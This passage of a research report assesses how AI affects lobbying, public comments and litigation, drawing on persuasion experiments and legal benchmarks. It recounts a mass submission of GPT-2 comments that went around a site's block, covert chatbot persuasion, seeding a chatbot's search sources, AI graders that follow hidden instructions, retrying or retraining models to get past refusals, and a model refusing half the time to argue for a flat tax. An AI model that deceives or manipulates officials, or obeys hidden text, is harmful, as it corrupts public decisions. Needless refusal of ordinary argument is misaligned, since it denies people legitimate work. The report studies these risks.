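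Agencies may also respond to a sophisticated comment because it suggests that its sender can sue. That signal will weaken once anyone can produce comments as sophisticated as a law firm's, and officials may start to ask who is behind a comment. They would still have to answer any significant objections it raises.

Poorer organisations could also gain a lot from AI. Carpenter and colleagues suggest that giving them legal and technical help might reduce inequality in rulemaking, and AI can provide such help cheaply. A credit union that has never commented on a rule has more to gain from AI than a bank that already employs specialists. Widespread use by such organisations could narrow the gap in drafting but leave the gaps in private data, access to officials and money for lawsuits as wide as before.

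Researchers observed all these patterns when expert comments were fairly scarce. An official who now reads ten detailed submissions carefully could not give the same attention to a thousand, so each might have less effect than researchers found in the earlier studies.

### Elected boards

Volume could matter more to officials who depend on votes. The South Coast board, many of whose members are local politicians, voted in line with most of the emails it received, but it was also under other pressures.

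The closest statistical evidence comes from Alexander Sahn's study of about 42,500 public comments at meetings of San Francisco's planning commission. California YIMBY, a group that campaigns for more housing, summarises the study in *Unrepresentative Sample* (2024). It reports that projects with more favourable comments were more likely to win approval, even though the commenters were older, whiter and more often homeowners than the city as a whole. This is again only a correlation, and a well-designed building may please both the neighbours and the commission. The commissioners are also appointed, so the study doesn't show how elected officials behave.

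Sahn and Simko, in *Public Commenting and Accountability*, suggest that elected politicians might listen to a vocal minority because people who comment tend to be well informed and engaged, and may be among the few voters able to hold a local politician to account. On that view, comments matter because the commenters vote, and AI-written messages would influence a board only as long as its members believed that real voters had sent them. It is plausible that elected boards respond more than agencies to the number of comments, but this is unproven because none of these studies compares the two on the same kind of decision.

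## Experiments on persuading officials and the public

In an experiment, researchers decide at random who receives a message, so the results don't depend on where lobbyists choose to lobby. Experiments on officials suggest that AI-written messages can pass as genuine, but that good research from a lobbyist changes few legislators' positions. Members of the public are easier to persuade, and AI now changes their minds more than expert human persuaders do, at least among people who agree to a long conversation.

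### Machine-written comments on Idaho's Medicaid plan

In October 2019, Max Weiss, then a student, tested whether a federal agency could keep out public comments that no person had written. The government was taking comments on Idaho's plan to attach work requirements to Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. In *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites*, Weiss describes retraining the smallest version of GPT-2, a language model from that year, on 18,896 comments about similar plans in 17 other states. The model produced 179,034 different comments. He read about 2,000 of them, kept the 1,001 that made the most sense, and had an old laptop submit them over four days. The website seems to have blocked the laptop after 897 comments, so he sent the rest through computers in Seattle and Frankfurt.

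His comments made up 55 percent of the 1,810 the agency received. Some described invented experiences, such as 35 years as a social worker in Idaho. He arranged to withdraw them all once the comment period closed, and gave the agency a list so it could remove them.

Weiss also paid 108 people to sort his comments from the others. All of them had first shown that they could spot obvious machine text, and they could earn a bonus for accuracy. They were right 49.6 percent of the time, no better than guessing.

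This is the simplest form of concentrated use, since one person with a laptop wrote most of the comments in a public docket. He could have sent far more, because he kept about half of the comments he read, and at that rate the full batch contained about 86,000 usable ones, over a hundred times the 809 that other people sent. But the people sorting the comments were online workers, not agency staff, and they saw only short ones. The test also couldn't show whether the comments would have affected the decision, and the studies of federal rules suggest that short comments like these rarely affect decisions.

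### Letters to state legislators

Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner, political scientists at Cornell, ran a larger test in 2020. According to The New Republic's *Here’s What Happened When ChatGPT Wrote to Elected Politicians*, they sent more than 7,000 state legislators 32,000 emails about guns, reproductive rights, education, health care, policing and taxes. Students wrote half of the emails. GPT-3, the leading language model at the time, wrote the other half after the researchers gave it a dozen of the students' letters as examples.

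Kreps and Kriner report in their account for Brookings that the response rates differed by only about 2 percentage points overall, and not at all on three of the six issues. On 16,000 letters, that gap means about 320 fewer replies, which is a small loss for someone who no longer has to pay people to write.

A reply is weak evidence of influence, because an aide can send a standard answer that the legislator never sees. It is better evidence of overload, since every reply takes office time. The experiment is also six years old. Models now write better letters, but legislators' staff have more reason to be suspicious, so the gap could be smaller or larger today.

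### Lobbyists' access and information

Lobbyists prefer a meeting to a reply, and money helps them get meetings. For *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, Kalla and Broockman (2016) worked with a political organisation that asked 191 congressional offices to meet some of its local members. All of these members had donated to campaigns, but the organisation mentioned this only to a random selection of the offices. Senior officials made themselves available three to four times as often when told the members were donors.

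*The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023) reports four experiments, with three real lobbyists in two state legislatures, that tested whether lobbyists' information changed what legislators did. In a Southern state, a disabled veteran who campaigned for other veterans briefed randomly chosen legislators in person about pending bills. They cosponsored 13.5 percent of the bills assigned for his briefings, compared with 16.3 percent in the control group. A staff member of the legislature's own veterans' caucus gave other legislators the same information, and they cosponsored 26.7 percent. Some of that increase came from the chance mix of bills assigned to the staffer, but about 4 points remained after the researchers adjusted for it.

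The other three experiments took place in a Northern state. Lobbyists for colleges sent legislators short research papers or forecasts about student aid and building grants, and asked them to tweet their support. In two of the experiments, legislators who received the research tweeted slightly less often than those who did not. In the third, no legislators tweeted.

These experiments could easily have missed a modest effect. One depended on nine tweets, six without the research and three with it. The veteran's results covered only 96 combinations of a legislator and a bill, and sampling error alone could have hidden an effect of about 4 points, as large as the staffer's.

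Still, two other experiments that Camp and colleagues describe fit the same pattern. In one, by Yan, phone calls from an interest group's staff did not make state legislators more likely to support its bill, but there was some evidence that calls from constituents did. In the other, by Grose and colleagues, lobbying a legislator's staff worked only when the lobbyist took them to dinner instead of meeting them in the capitol.

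None of these lobbyists used AI. Information is probably the easiest thing for AI to supply, but the legislators seem to have cared more about who was giving it to them. The solvent manufacturer could send every committee member an excellent brief and gain very little. It might do better to persuade the members' constituents to call, and AI could help with that. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, a 2026 study, found that conversations with AI had sizeable effects on both what people did and what they thought.

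### AI against expert persuaders

The most demanding comparison of AI with human persuaders is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), by a team at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. It analysed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the experiments on political views, each participant rated a British policy from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages for about 14 minutes with a person or an AI system, without being told which, and then rated the policy again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. The table shows how far each group of human persuaders moved opinion, relative to the control group, and how much further AI moved it.

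| Human persuaders | Who they were | Shift in opinion | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 132 online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Tournament winners | 87 of the best from 1,154 entrants | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 19 from a UK fundraising firm | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 56 who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

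The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours researching them and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Later, 43 of them returned for coaching, where they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Even after coaching, they trailed the AI by 4.1 points. AI also persuaded 48 percent of a policy's opponents to support it, compared with 24 to 34 percent for the various groups of human persuaders.

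Much of AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. These limits also cut the number of factual claims it made per conversation from about 37 to 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, those that made more claims changed opinions more.

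This result makes one part of the solvent campaign look less powerful. When the manufacturer's representative telephones an official, AI can suggest what to say, but the representative can't say it any faster than another lobbyist. Human lobbyists would also do better on the telephone than the debaters did at a keyboard. The debaters produced about 34 words a minute, much slower than ordinary speech, and the researchers had disabled pasting, so nobody could use a prepared answer. AI's lead may therefore be smaller in a meeting than in typed conversation.

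The team also tested whether AI could persuade people to donate money. It recruited 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for Save the Children for seven years. After a conversation with a canvasser or with Claude Opus 4.6, an AI model made by Anthropic, participants could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. AI increased the average donation by 21.3 pence, about three times the canvassers' increase of 6.6 pence. That multiple is uncertain because the canvassers' effect could plausibly be from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The difference of roughly 15 pence is much more certain, although giving away part of a small bonus is an easy decision.

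Most of the effect on opinions wore off. In a follow-up five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 to 1.9 points and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. Neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation after about four and a half months. Someone trying to influence an election next year would have to keep talking to voters, but the fading would matter much less if a committee voted the day after the conversation.

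### What makes AI persuasive

Some of the same researchers had already studied which features of AI make it persuasive. For *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults discuss one or more of 707 political issues with one of 19 models. Telling a model to concentrate on facts and evidence worked best, moving opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a model told only to be as persuasive as it could. Techniques that human campaigners use, such as appealing to the listener's moral values, did worse than simply telling the model to be persuasive.

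Model size mattered less. Ten times as much computing power in training was associated with a gain of about 1.6 points, while two versions of GPT-4o of similar size differed by 3.5 points because OpenAI had refined them differently. The researchers also trained a separate model to predict which reply would change someone's mind the most, and used it to choose from at least twelve drafts at each turn. This raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9, matching an earlier version of GPT-4o. A principal and its poorer opponents may therefore be able to run persuasive campaigns without the largest models.

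Tailoring the argument to the listener added only about 0.4 points. Petrova (2026), in *How generative artificial intelligence is upending theories of political persuasion*, reports on research in which neither tailored messages nor conversations did better than a single basic argument. In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, however, conversations moved opinion 41 to 52 percent more than a 200-word written message. Both sets of results are evidence against the fear that AI will exploit each person's particular weaknesses.

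The 2025 experiments are weaker evidence against tailoring arguments to legislators, because they used details such as a person's age, party and reasons for their opinion. The solvent manufacturer could tell a legislator how many people in her district work at a particular factory, which is a different argument rather than a rewording of the same one.

### The accuracy of AI's claims

Hackenburg and colleagues used software, checked against professional fact-checkers, to rate the accuracy of 466,769 claims from the 2025 conversations. The software rated 81 percent as accurate. Accuracy fell when the models were pushed to be more persuasive. When one version of GPT-4o was instructed to concentrate on facts and evidence, 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions.

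The false claims were probably a by-product of making so many claims. When the researchers told one model to invent information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. In the 2026 experiments, however, the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no relation to whether participants thought they had been lied to.

Officials have staff who can check claims, but checking is slow. If an aide needed five minutes per claim, checking the 37 claims from one 14-minute conversation would take about three hours. This kind of persuasion can therefore cause overload too, especially if an agency must answer the claims in writing.

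In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI that argued for or against it. The AI could substantially increase belief in the theory as well as reduce it, and participants rated it as more informative when it argued for the theory. But a later correction reversed the increase in belief, and instructing the model to give only accurate information made it much worse at promoting conspiracies.

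### Getting people to listen

Several other experiments confirm that AI can change political opinions when people talk to it or read what it writes. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models on 19,145 people and found them more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. In an experiment before the 2024 US presidential election, described by Smithsonian Magazine, Trump supporters moved almost four points towards Kamala Harris after about six minutes with a chatbot that favoured her. Harris supporters moved more than two points the other way. The effects were larger in Canada and Poland, where opposition voters often moved by 10 points or more (Waldron, 2026, *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*).

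In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) examined what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against each user's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third did the same and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

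Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy, while the one open conversation moved it by 21 points. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger chatbots pose to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users into a political argument.

The difference might shrink with time. If the open conversation's effect faded as much as AI's did in the 2026 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, only about 3 of the 21 points would remain after several months. A covert campaign could also continue for years and reach everyone who uses a popular chatbot. But only the chatbot's developer, or someone who had gained control of it, could run such a campaign, and most principals can't develop a popular chatbot or gain control of one.

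For everyone else, the main obstacle is getting a reply. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, cites a campaign in the 2026 midterm elections that used AI to text voters and heard back from 1.7 percent of them. Even if everyone who replied had moved by 12.9 points, the average shift across all the voters texted would have been only about 0.2 points. Tadepalli also notes that Republicans did about 90 percent of the spending on AI-generated advertisements and lost badly. This is weak evidence because they might have lost by more without the advertisements.

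Cost estimates also reflect how hard it is to get attention. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, compared chatbots with ordinary campaigning, including the cost of reaching voters. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, reports their estimate as $48 to $75 per persuaded voter for a chatbot and $100 for ordinary methods. The saving is worthwhile, but far smaller than the fall in the cost of drafting a lawsuit or a comment.

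### From the public to officials

The experiments on AI conversations recruited members of the public, so their results may not apply to judges, legislators or agency staff. Getting officials' attention is less of an obstacle, because listening to interested parties is part of their job. A legislator who agrees to meet a lobbyist is more like the person in the open conversation than the one whose chatbot occasionally slips in an argument. But she can take only a few such meetings, and donors get them more easily. Persuasive AI would therefore be most useful to those who already have access to officials.

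Officials also know more about their subject than most people do. In the 2026 experiments, AI's lead over human persuaders was only slightly smaller among people who knew more about an issue (5.4 points) than among those who knew relatively little (7.0 points). But an agency chemist who has worked on solvents for twenty years knows far more than any of these participants, so this comparison doesn't show how she would respond.

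Knowing what the other side wants seems to offer better protection. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, a 2026 experiment on 60 British policy issues, found that chatbots were less persuasive when people knew the chatbots were trying to persuade them. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, also a 2026 experiment, software pointed out a chatbot's manipulative tactics during the conversation. Participants moved 3.3 points towards the view the chatbot was promoting, compared with 15.3 points without the warnings. Officials nearly always know a lobbyist's aim, which may be why the legislators in the lobbying experiments paid more attention to a caucus staffer than to an advocate with the same facts.

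Officials usually also hear from opponents, whereas nobody argued the other side in the conversations with AI. The corrections that Costello and colleagues tested suggest that a good reply can undo much of the effect. Opponents will normally reply in a rulemaking or a lawsuit, but often can't after a private meeting. A lobbyist can also repeat an argument every month as its effect fades, although Hackenburg and colleagues did not test whether the effects of repeated conversations add up.

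Officials' own use of chatbots gives AI another way to persuade them. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino 2026) describes experiments in which a language model tried to change people's minds on matters of opinion, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. People who believed they were talking to AI argued back less and were persuaded more than people who believed they were talking to another person. They tended to think that arguing was pointless because the machine wouldn't change its position.

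An aide who asks a chatbot to summarise the case for a solvent ban may treat the chatbot as a source with no stake in the outcome, much as legislators treated the caucus staffer. Covert persuasion had only a small effect on ordinary users, but it could affect an aide more. The economic policy may seldom have come up in those users' conversations, while an aide might spend a whole afternoon asking about one bill. The manufacturer would still need a way to influence the chatbot's answers, such as filling the web pages it searches with favourable material.

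AI's lead of about 5 points over debaters and canvassers therefore doesn't measure the advantage AI would give a lobbyist. Most officials are probably harder to persuade than the participants were. The most likely exceptions are officials with little time, no expert staff and no contact with the other side, such as part-time legislators or small-town councillors.

### What AI developers do about persuasion

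Leading AI developers publish safety frameworks, which list the dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do if a model has them. They have disagreed about whether to include persuasion. OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, tracked it alongside hacking and biological weapons. In April 2025 the company removed persuasion and said it would deal with the risk in other ways, including rules against using its products for political campaigning or lobbying. In September 2025 Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its framework, which covers models that people could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, causing severe harm.

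A threshold for manipulation might not apply to the solvent campaign. The AI systems that beat the debaters did so mostly by supplying large amounts of information, which a company may lawfully do. A rule against lobbying would apply but would be hard to enforce when each request looks like ordinary office work.

Models are inconsistent about refusing to produce persuasive material. When Costello and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to promote conspiracy theories, it almost always refused, which suggests that developers can block plainly false persuasion if they choose. Deciding what to block is harder in ordinary politics. While preparing *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, the researchers found that a later OpenAI model refused to argue for a flat tax in five out of ten attempts. Someone who met such a refusal could ask again, or retrain a small open model that no developer supervises.

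## Tests of AI on legal and lobbying work

People who call AI "superhuman" at law or lobbying may mean that it is faster than a professional, cheaper, better than the average professional or better than the best one. Someone using AI to overload an institution needs only speed, low cost and passable quality, but winning arguments that ought to lose requires AI that is better than the opposing lawyers. AI is already faster and cheaper at research and drafting, and it has beaten ordinary lawyers on several kinds of short written task. No published test seems to show it running a lawsuit or a lobbying campaign better than a leading lawyer or lobbyist.

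### How a legal benchmark works

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a method for scoring the answers. Harvey, a company that sells AI tools to law firms, released its Legal Agent Benchmark (LAB) in May 2026. According to Mercor's *Harvey LAB*, practising lawyers broke real client matters into tasks that a partner would give an associate. They wrote a rubric for each task, listing what a partner or client would check. The AI system receives a folder of documents and must produce a finished memo, marked-up contract or court filing. Other AI models grade the result, marking each rubric item as met or not met.

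A task counts as passed only if the answer meets every item. LawSites' *Some Thoughts on Harvey's Launch of LAB* (2026) describes one task with 57 items covering nine legal issues planted in the documents. The rationale for giving no partial credit is that if a memo on an acquisition catches eight of ten serious risks, either of the two it misses could still wreck the deal.

Vals AI, a company that tests AI models, ranked Google's Gemini 4 Argon first in *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026) on November 19. The model fully passed 27.1 percent of the 120 tasks, and two Muse models followed with 25.0 percent each. Zhang and colleagues report that in Vals AI's October run, which used an earlier version of the tasks, the leading model passed about a quarter. With 120 tasks, the standard error on a score near 27 percent is about 4 points, so the order of the top few models means little.

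### Why the scores look so low

Gemini 4 Argon passed 27 percent of the tasks but met 96.3 percent of the rubric items. If every task had 57 items and the model's mistakes fell at random, it would pass 0.963⁵⁷, or about 12 percent, of the tasks. Its actual pass rate is higher because its mistakes cluster in some tasks, and probably also because many rubrics have fewer than 57 items. On the same assumptions, a model that met 98.8 percent of the items would pass half the tasks. A small improvement in accuracy could therefore greatly increase the share of tasks passed.

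Grading mistakes also lower the score. If the graders wrongly failed 1 percent of items, a flawless answer to the 57-item task would pass 56 percent of the time. Before the November run, Harvey removed 17 rubric items that no answer could have met. Until then, those items might have made as many as 17 of the 120 tasks impossible to pass. Vals AI lists scores for 44 models but none for lawyers, so readers can't tell whether a good associate would pass 20 percent of the tasks or 90 percent.

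All-or-nothing scoring is too strict a test for a campaign meant to exhaust an opponent, though it makes sense for an acquisition. The solvent manufacturer wants sixty towns to spend money on lawyers, and a complaint that meets 96 percent of a partner's requirements would usually be enough. Invented facts are a greater risk to the manufacturer because a judge could punish it for them.

Artificial Analysis, a second testing company, worked with Harvey to develop a version of the test that penalises such inventions. In the *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark*, an answer scores zero if it contains a *material hallucination*, an invention that would mislead the reader on a point of substance. Astra for Law, a version of OpenAI's model configured for legal work, leads with 20.8 percent. The table compares five models that appear in both rankings.

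| Model | Score without the penalty | Score with the penalty | Material hallucinations per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wonder Full | 23.3% | 13.1% | 0.62 |
| Qwen 4 Max | 21.3% | 9.4% | 0.36 |
| Grok 4.7 | 18.3% | 9.4% | 0.74 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 16.3% | 15.0% | 0.06 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 5.0% | 7.2% | 0.75 |

The two companies also used different graders and software, so the penalty can't explain every difference, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored higher with the penalty than without it. But the choice of model would matter to anyone filing in bulk. Astra for Law averages 0.03 material hallucinations per task, so sixty pieces of its work would contain about two, compared with about 37 for Wonder Full.

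The best scores are probably rising. In July, Artificial Analysis' *Announcing Harvey LAB-AA* (2026) reported a top score of 14.2 percent, with no penalty for hallucinations. The later test produced a higher top score even though it was apparently stricter. The tasks and graders have changed since July, so the difference between the two scores doesn't measure the rate of progress.

AI models do this work quickly and cheaply. Gemini 4 Argon took 29 minutes and $10.55 per task, and Muse Ember, which scored 2 points lower, took six minutes and 12 cents. A campaign of sixty tasks would cost $633 with Gemini 4 Argon, less than Verisign's lawyers charged for an hour. If a lawyer at $1,000 an hour then spent three hours checking each document before signing it, the checking would cost $180,000, so human review would account for nearly all the expense of a careful campaign.

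### What a rubric can measure

A rubric gives points for the arguments its writer expected. An AI system that found a winning argument nobody had thought of would get no points for it, and might lose marks for departing from the expected solution. Benchmarks of this kind can therefore show that AI matches the lawyers who wrote them, but they are badly suited to showing that it is better than the best lawyers.

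Nagl (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed research on grading legal answers and found that a task-specific rubric did more than anything else to bring AI graders into agreement with human ones. No study had properly tested how AI graders treat a defensible answer that differs from the model solution. AI graders also tend to favour long answers, and they can follow instructions hidden in the text they are grading. Nagl focuses mainly on law exams and does not claim that his findings apply to legal practice.

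Human graders are not fully reliable either. Nagl cites a German experiment in which 15 or 16 people graded each of 15 mock exams. The highest and lowest grades for the same exam differed by an average of 6.5 points on an 18-point scale. People also give higher grades to longer answers and to legal jargon, both of which language models produce easily, so blind grading by lawyers does not remove every bias in AI's favour.

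### Comparisons with lawyers

The most careful comparison of AI and lawyers, Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025), tested legal research. Four AI products and a group of lawyers from a US firm answered 200 questions of the kind that come up in private practice. The lawyers had two weeks and could use any research tool except generative AI. Other lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing who had written them. Accuracy counted for 50 percent of the score, the sources cited for 40 percent and presentation for 10 percent. The lawyers scored 69 percent, and the AI products scored between 74 and 78 percent.

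AI did better on 150 of the questions. The lawyers were ahead on four of the ten question types, and their advantage seemed to come from questions that depended on context, judgment or the laws of several states. They also lost marks when short answers left out elements that the reference answers contained, though a busy judge might have preferred the shorter answers. Vals AI also reports that AI's average lead was 31 points where it won and its average deficit was 9 points where it lost. Those margins would imply an overall gap of about 21 points, not the 5 to 9 points shown by the overall scores, so the overall scores are safer to rely on.

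LawSites' *AI Tools Match or Exceed Human Lawyers in Contract Drafting Benchmark Study* (2025) reports that lawyers produced a reliable first draft 56.7 percent of the time on average. The best AI tool, Gemini 2.5 Pro, roughly tied with the best lawyer, scoring 73.3 percent to the lawyer's 70 percent, a difference of one draft in 30. Because the study tested 13 AI tools, there is a good chance that luck helped the top one.

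Stanford University's *AI outperforms law professors in blind study* (2026) reports that law professors preferred AI's answers to their peers' answers 75 percent of the time, and flagged AI's answers as misleading or harmful far less often. The University of Copenhagen's *Law Professors prefer AI* (2026) reports that the test involved 16 professors and 40 questions of the sort that students ask in a contracts course. Explaining a rule to a student is a useful skill for a lawyer, but the test did not measure how well AI argues against an opponent.

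There is much less evidence on oral argument. In July 2025 the appellate lawyer Adam Unikowsky gave Claude Opus 4 the briefs from *Williams v. Reed*, a case he had argued in the US Supreme Court, and asked it the justices' actual questions. He concluded that "a robot lawyer would be an above-average Supreme Court advocate". Ho and Martin (2026), in *An AI Playground for the Courts*, found many of the answers plausible, but noted that Claude sometimes missed the point of a question and that the audio needed a lot of editing. Unikowsky knew which answers were Claude's. The questions were also fixed in advance, so no justice could press Claude on a weak reply, and handling such follow-up questions is most of what makes oral argument hard. The model is now well over a year old, and a newer one might do considerably better.

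Most available assessments of AI-written briefs come from people with a stake in the result. OpenAI (2026), in *Astra for Law leads in legal intelligence*, calls its own product a top performer on a brief-writing benchmark that Harvey helped to develop. Moskovitz (2026), who runs an appellate practice, thinks in *Are AI-generated briefs persuasive?* that AI writes well-researched, logically organised briefs but that experienced appellate lawyers are still better at strategy and persuasion. In *The brief on my desk is good*, Mixon (2026), who manages attorneys at a California court, makes the narrower and more plausible point that polished writing no longer shows that a lawyer has done the thinking. The most useful test would have sitting judges read unlabelled briefs by AI and by leading advocates, but no such test seems to have been published.

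### Who makes the tests

Most of these tests come from companies with a commercial interest in AI. Harvey sells legal AI, and a benchmark on which general-purpose models fail most tasks could help it argue that law firms need a specialised product. Vals AI sells evaluations and has acknowledged a customer relationship with at least one company in its research study. Mercor, which reports a top score of 27.4 percent on the 1,749 public tasks, supplies experts and training data to AI developers. Zhang and colleagues, who cite legal benchmarks as evidence of AI's limits, work for micro1, which publishes three of those benchmarks.

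Vendors in the Vals AI studies are allowed to withdraw before publication, which may affect the results more than any bias in the grading. According to LawSites' *Legal AI Tools Show Promise in First-of-Its-Kind Benchmark Study* (2025), LexisNexis pulled out of every task but legal research after the first report had been written. Products that did badly are more likely to be withdrawn, while the lawyers could not withdraw. The published averages may therefore overstate how well legal AI products perform as a group, though withdrawals don't inflate the individual scores that are published.

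### From finding bills to rewriting them

*Large Language Models as Corporate Lobbyists*, a January 2023 paper by the law and AI researcher John Nay, was an early test of AI as a lobbyist. Nay gave an OpenAI model called text-davinci-003 information about bills in Congress and about public companies, and asked whether each bill was relevant to a given company. When the model answered yes, it drafted a letter asking the bill's sponsor for changes that would benefit the company. Nay checked the yes-or-no answers against hundreds of labelled examples. Always answering no would usually have been right, because most bills don't affect most companies. The model did better than that rule, while OpenAI's previous model had done worse. Nay did not test whether the letters would persuade anyone.

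Sanders and Schneier described a more ambitious use in *How AI Could Write Our Laws* (2023). Lobbyists already write *microlegislation*, the political scientist Amy McKay's term for small pieces of legal text that serve a narrow interest, often without anyone else noticing. Sanders and Schneier suggested that AI could search for it systematically by generating many small changes to a bill, estimating what each would be worth to a client and working out how to get the best ones adopted.

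Suppose a bill bans products containing the solvent if they are "sold" after a certain date. Changing "sold" to "manufactured" would let the company go on selling its existing stock. If this change is worth $10 million to the company and has a 2 percent chance of adoption, its expected value is $200,000. Removing the ban might be worth $200 million, but if the chance of that is only 0.05 percent, the expected value is $100,000. The one-word change is the better request, and a search through every clause of the bill might find fifty more like it.

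Language models can generate the candidates. Estimating what each is worth would require the company's sales and stock figures, which its opponents don't have. Estimating the chance of adoption depends on knowing the legislators and their staff, and mistakes there could make the ranking useless. Nobody seems to have publicly shown the whole search working. Opponents and legislative staff could use the same method to find who gains from an odd phrase, but they would need enough time before the vote to run it and act on the result.

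### AI's comments on real federal rules

AI has improved a good deal at the individual skills since 2023, and it now out-argues expert persuaders in typed conversation. *DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test on policy work itself. Researchers from Stanford, Cornell and New York University collected 42.3 million comments sent to 44 US agencies between 2016 and 2026. They then gave five language models the proposals from 558 rulemakings, asked how each proposal should change, and compared the answers with what people had told the agency.

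Without special instructions, only 18 to 30 percent of the models' claims matched one that a real commenter had made. The models matched commenters' style and framing much better, at 65 to 82 percent. Their claims were also milder and drier than people's. GPT-5-mini asked for a modification in 86 percent of its claims and opposed a proposal outright in 5 percent, compared with 44 and 30 percent for people. Sixty percent of its arguments were about procedure, and less than 1 percent drew on experience.

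Spangher and colleagues set out to measure how well the models represent the public, and they treat the low match as a failure to do so. The low match is weaker evidence about lobbying, because the test doesn't distinguish between a worthless claim that no human commenter made and one that could be the best objection on the docket. New points may also take an agency more work than familiar ones. The models' claims covered 78 to 99 percent of a proposal's provisions, while people addressed 46 percent, so the models already tend towards the kind of blanket commenting that the solvent manufacturer would want.

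GPT-5 also covered more of the claims that people had made when it answered in turn as seven kinds of commenter, such as an industry representative or an affected individual. Its combined output covered 60 percent of those claims, up from 38 percent, mostly because it made several times as many claims. A lobbyist could use this method to anticipate most of an opponent's objections before the comment period opens.

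Other results suggest that AI may not help every party equally. Where a model and a real commenter addressed the same point, most of the models agreed most often with government or industry and least often with labor unions. About three-quarters of the unions' claims concerned safety, compared with 6 percent of the models'. Telling a model to argue like a union advocate did not eliminate this difference. A union that relied on an off-the-shelf chatbot might therefore get weaker help than a trade association would, though newer models could differ. GPT-5, the most recent model tested, came out in 2025 and ran at a low reasoning setting, without a client's private data or instructions.

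### Work outside the tests

Harvey's benchmark supplies the documents, but in a real lawsuit someone must first find out what happened, often from people who are frightened, forgetful or dishonest. AI can plan an interview and might conduct one by telephone, so some of this work should become easier to automate as models improve. But courts hear facts from witnesses who testify under oath and face questions from the other side, and better drafting can't produce a witness to something that didn't happen.

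*Discovery*, the stage at which each side must hand over relevant documents, should suit AI well because so much of it is reading. A litigant could also concentrate its use of AI on a single opponent. For example, a manufacturer could have AI write document requests that would take a town clerk weeks to answer. Judges can refuse requests that are out of proportion to the case, but only after somebody objects. The benchmarks give the AI system no opponent, so they don't test this tactic or negotiation, where a good offer depends on what the other side is hiding and what it will accept.

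Another gap is that a benchmark task takes minutes or hours, while a lawsuit can take years, during which an early concession may become important. In a campaign of sixty suits, the manufacturer's system would also have to avoid telling a court in Ohio that the solvent is harmless and a court in Oregon that users had been warned of its dangers. A town's lawyer with decent search software could find the contradiction and use it. Results on single documents show little about whether AI can keep a long campaign consistent.

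Human institutions impose the remaining limits, such as the need for a lawyer's signature in federal court and the few hours officials have for meetings. Zhang and colleagues argue that leading law firms keep an advantage through reputation and client relationships, which matter most when mistakes are expensive and quality is hard to judge. In their model, clients are also less willing to allow AI on a case when more money is at stake.

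Market data offer some support for this. According to Zhang and colleagues, the largest US law firms reported 13 percent more revenue in 2025 with almost no increase in hours billed, so clients were paying considerably more per hour for elite lawyers three years after ChatGPT appeared. But these figures predate the strongest current models, and they reflect clients who wanted to win important cases. A company that only wanted delay could use cheaper lawyers and a lot of AI.

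## What judges and officials report, and the measures they have taken

Patrick Schiltz, chief judge of the federal district court in Minnesota, has called the surge in AI-assisted filings by people without lawyers "an existential threat to the federal courts". The law firm ArentFox Schiff quotes him in *AI-Powered Pro Se Litigation Is Flooding Federal Courts*, an alert for business clients. Kim reports in *How courts are coping with a flood of AI-generated lawsuits* (2026) that Maritza Braswell, a federal magistrate judge in Colorado, spends most days reading papers from people without lawyers, but finds many of the AI-assisted ones easier to follow than those litigants wrote without AI.

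The two judges may agree about the facts. Clear prose makes each paper quicker to read, but a judge who gets fifty papers in a case that used to bring five still has more to read. Vera Scanlon, chief magistrate judge of a federal court in New York, has seen both benefits and problems from AI. According to Bloomberg Law's *Pro Se Workers' AI Assists Lead Courts to Warnings, Sanctions*, she told a lawyers' conference that people without lawyers now file "better pleadings", but she also recalled a brief that seemed sensible at first and turned out to cite non-existent cases.

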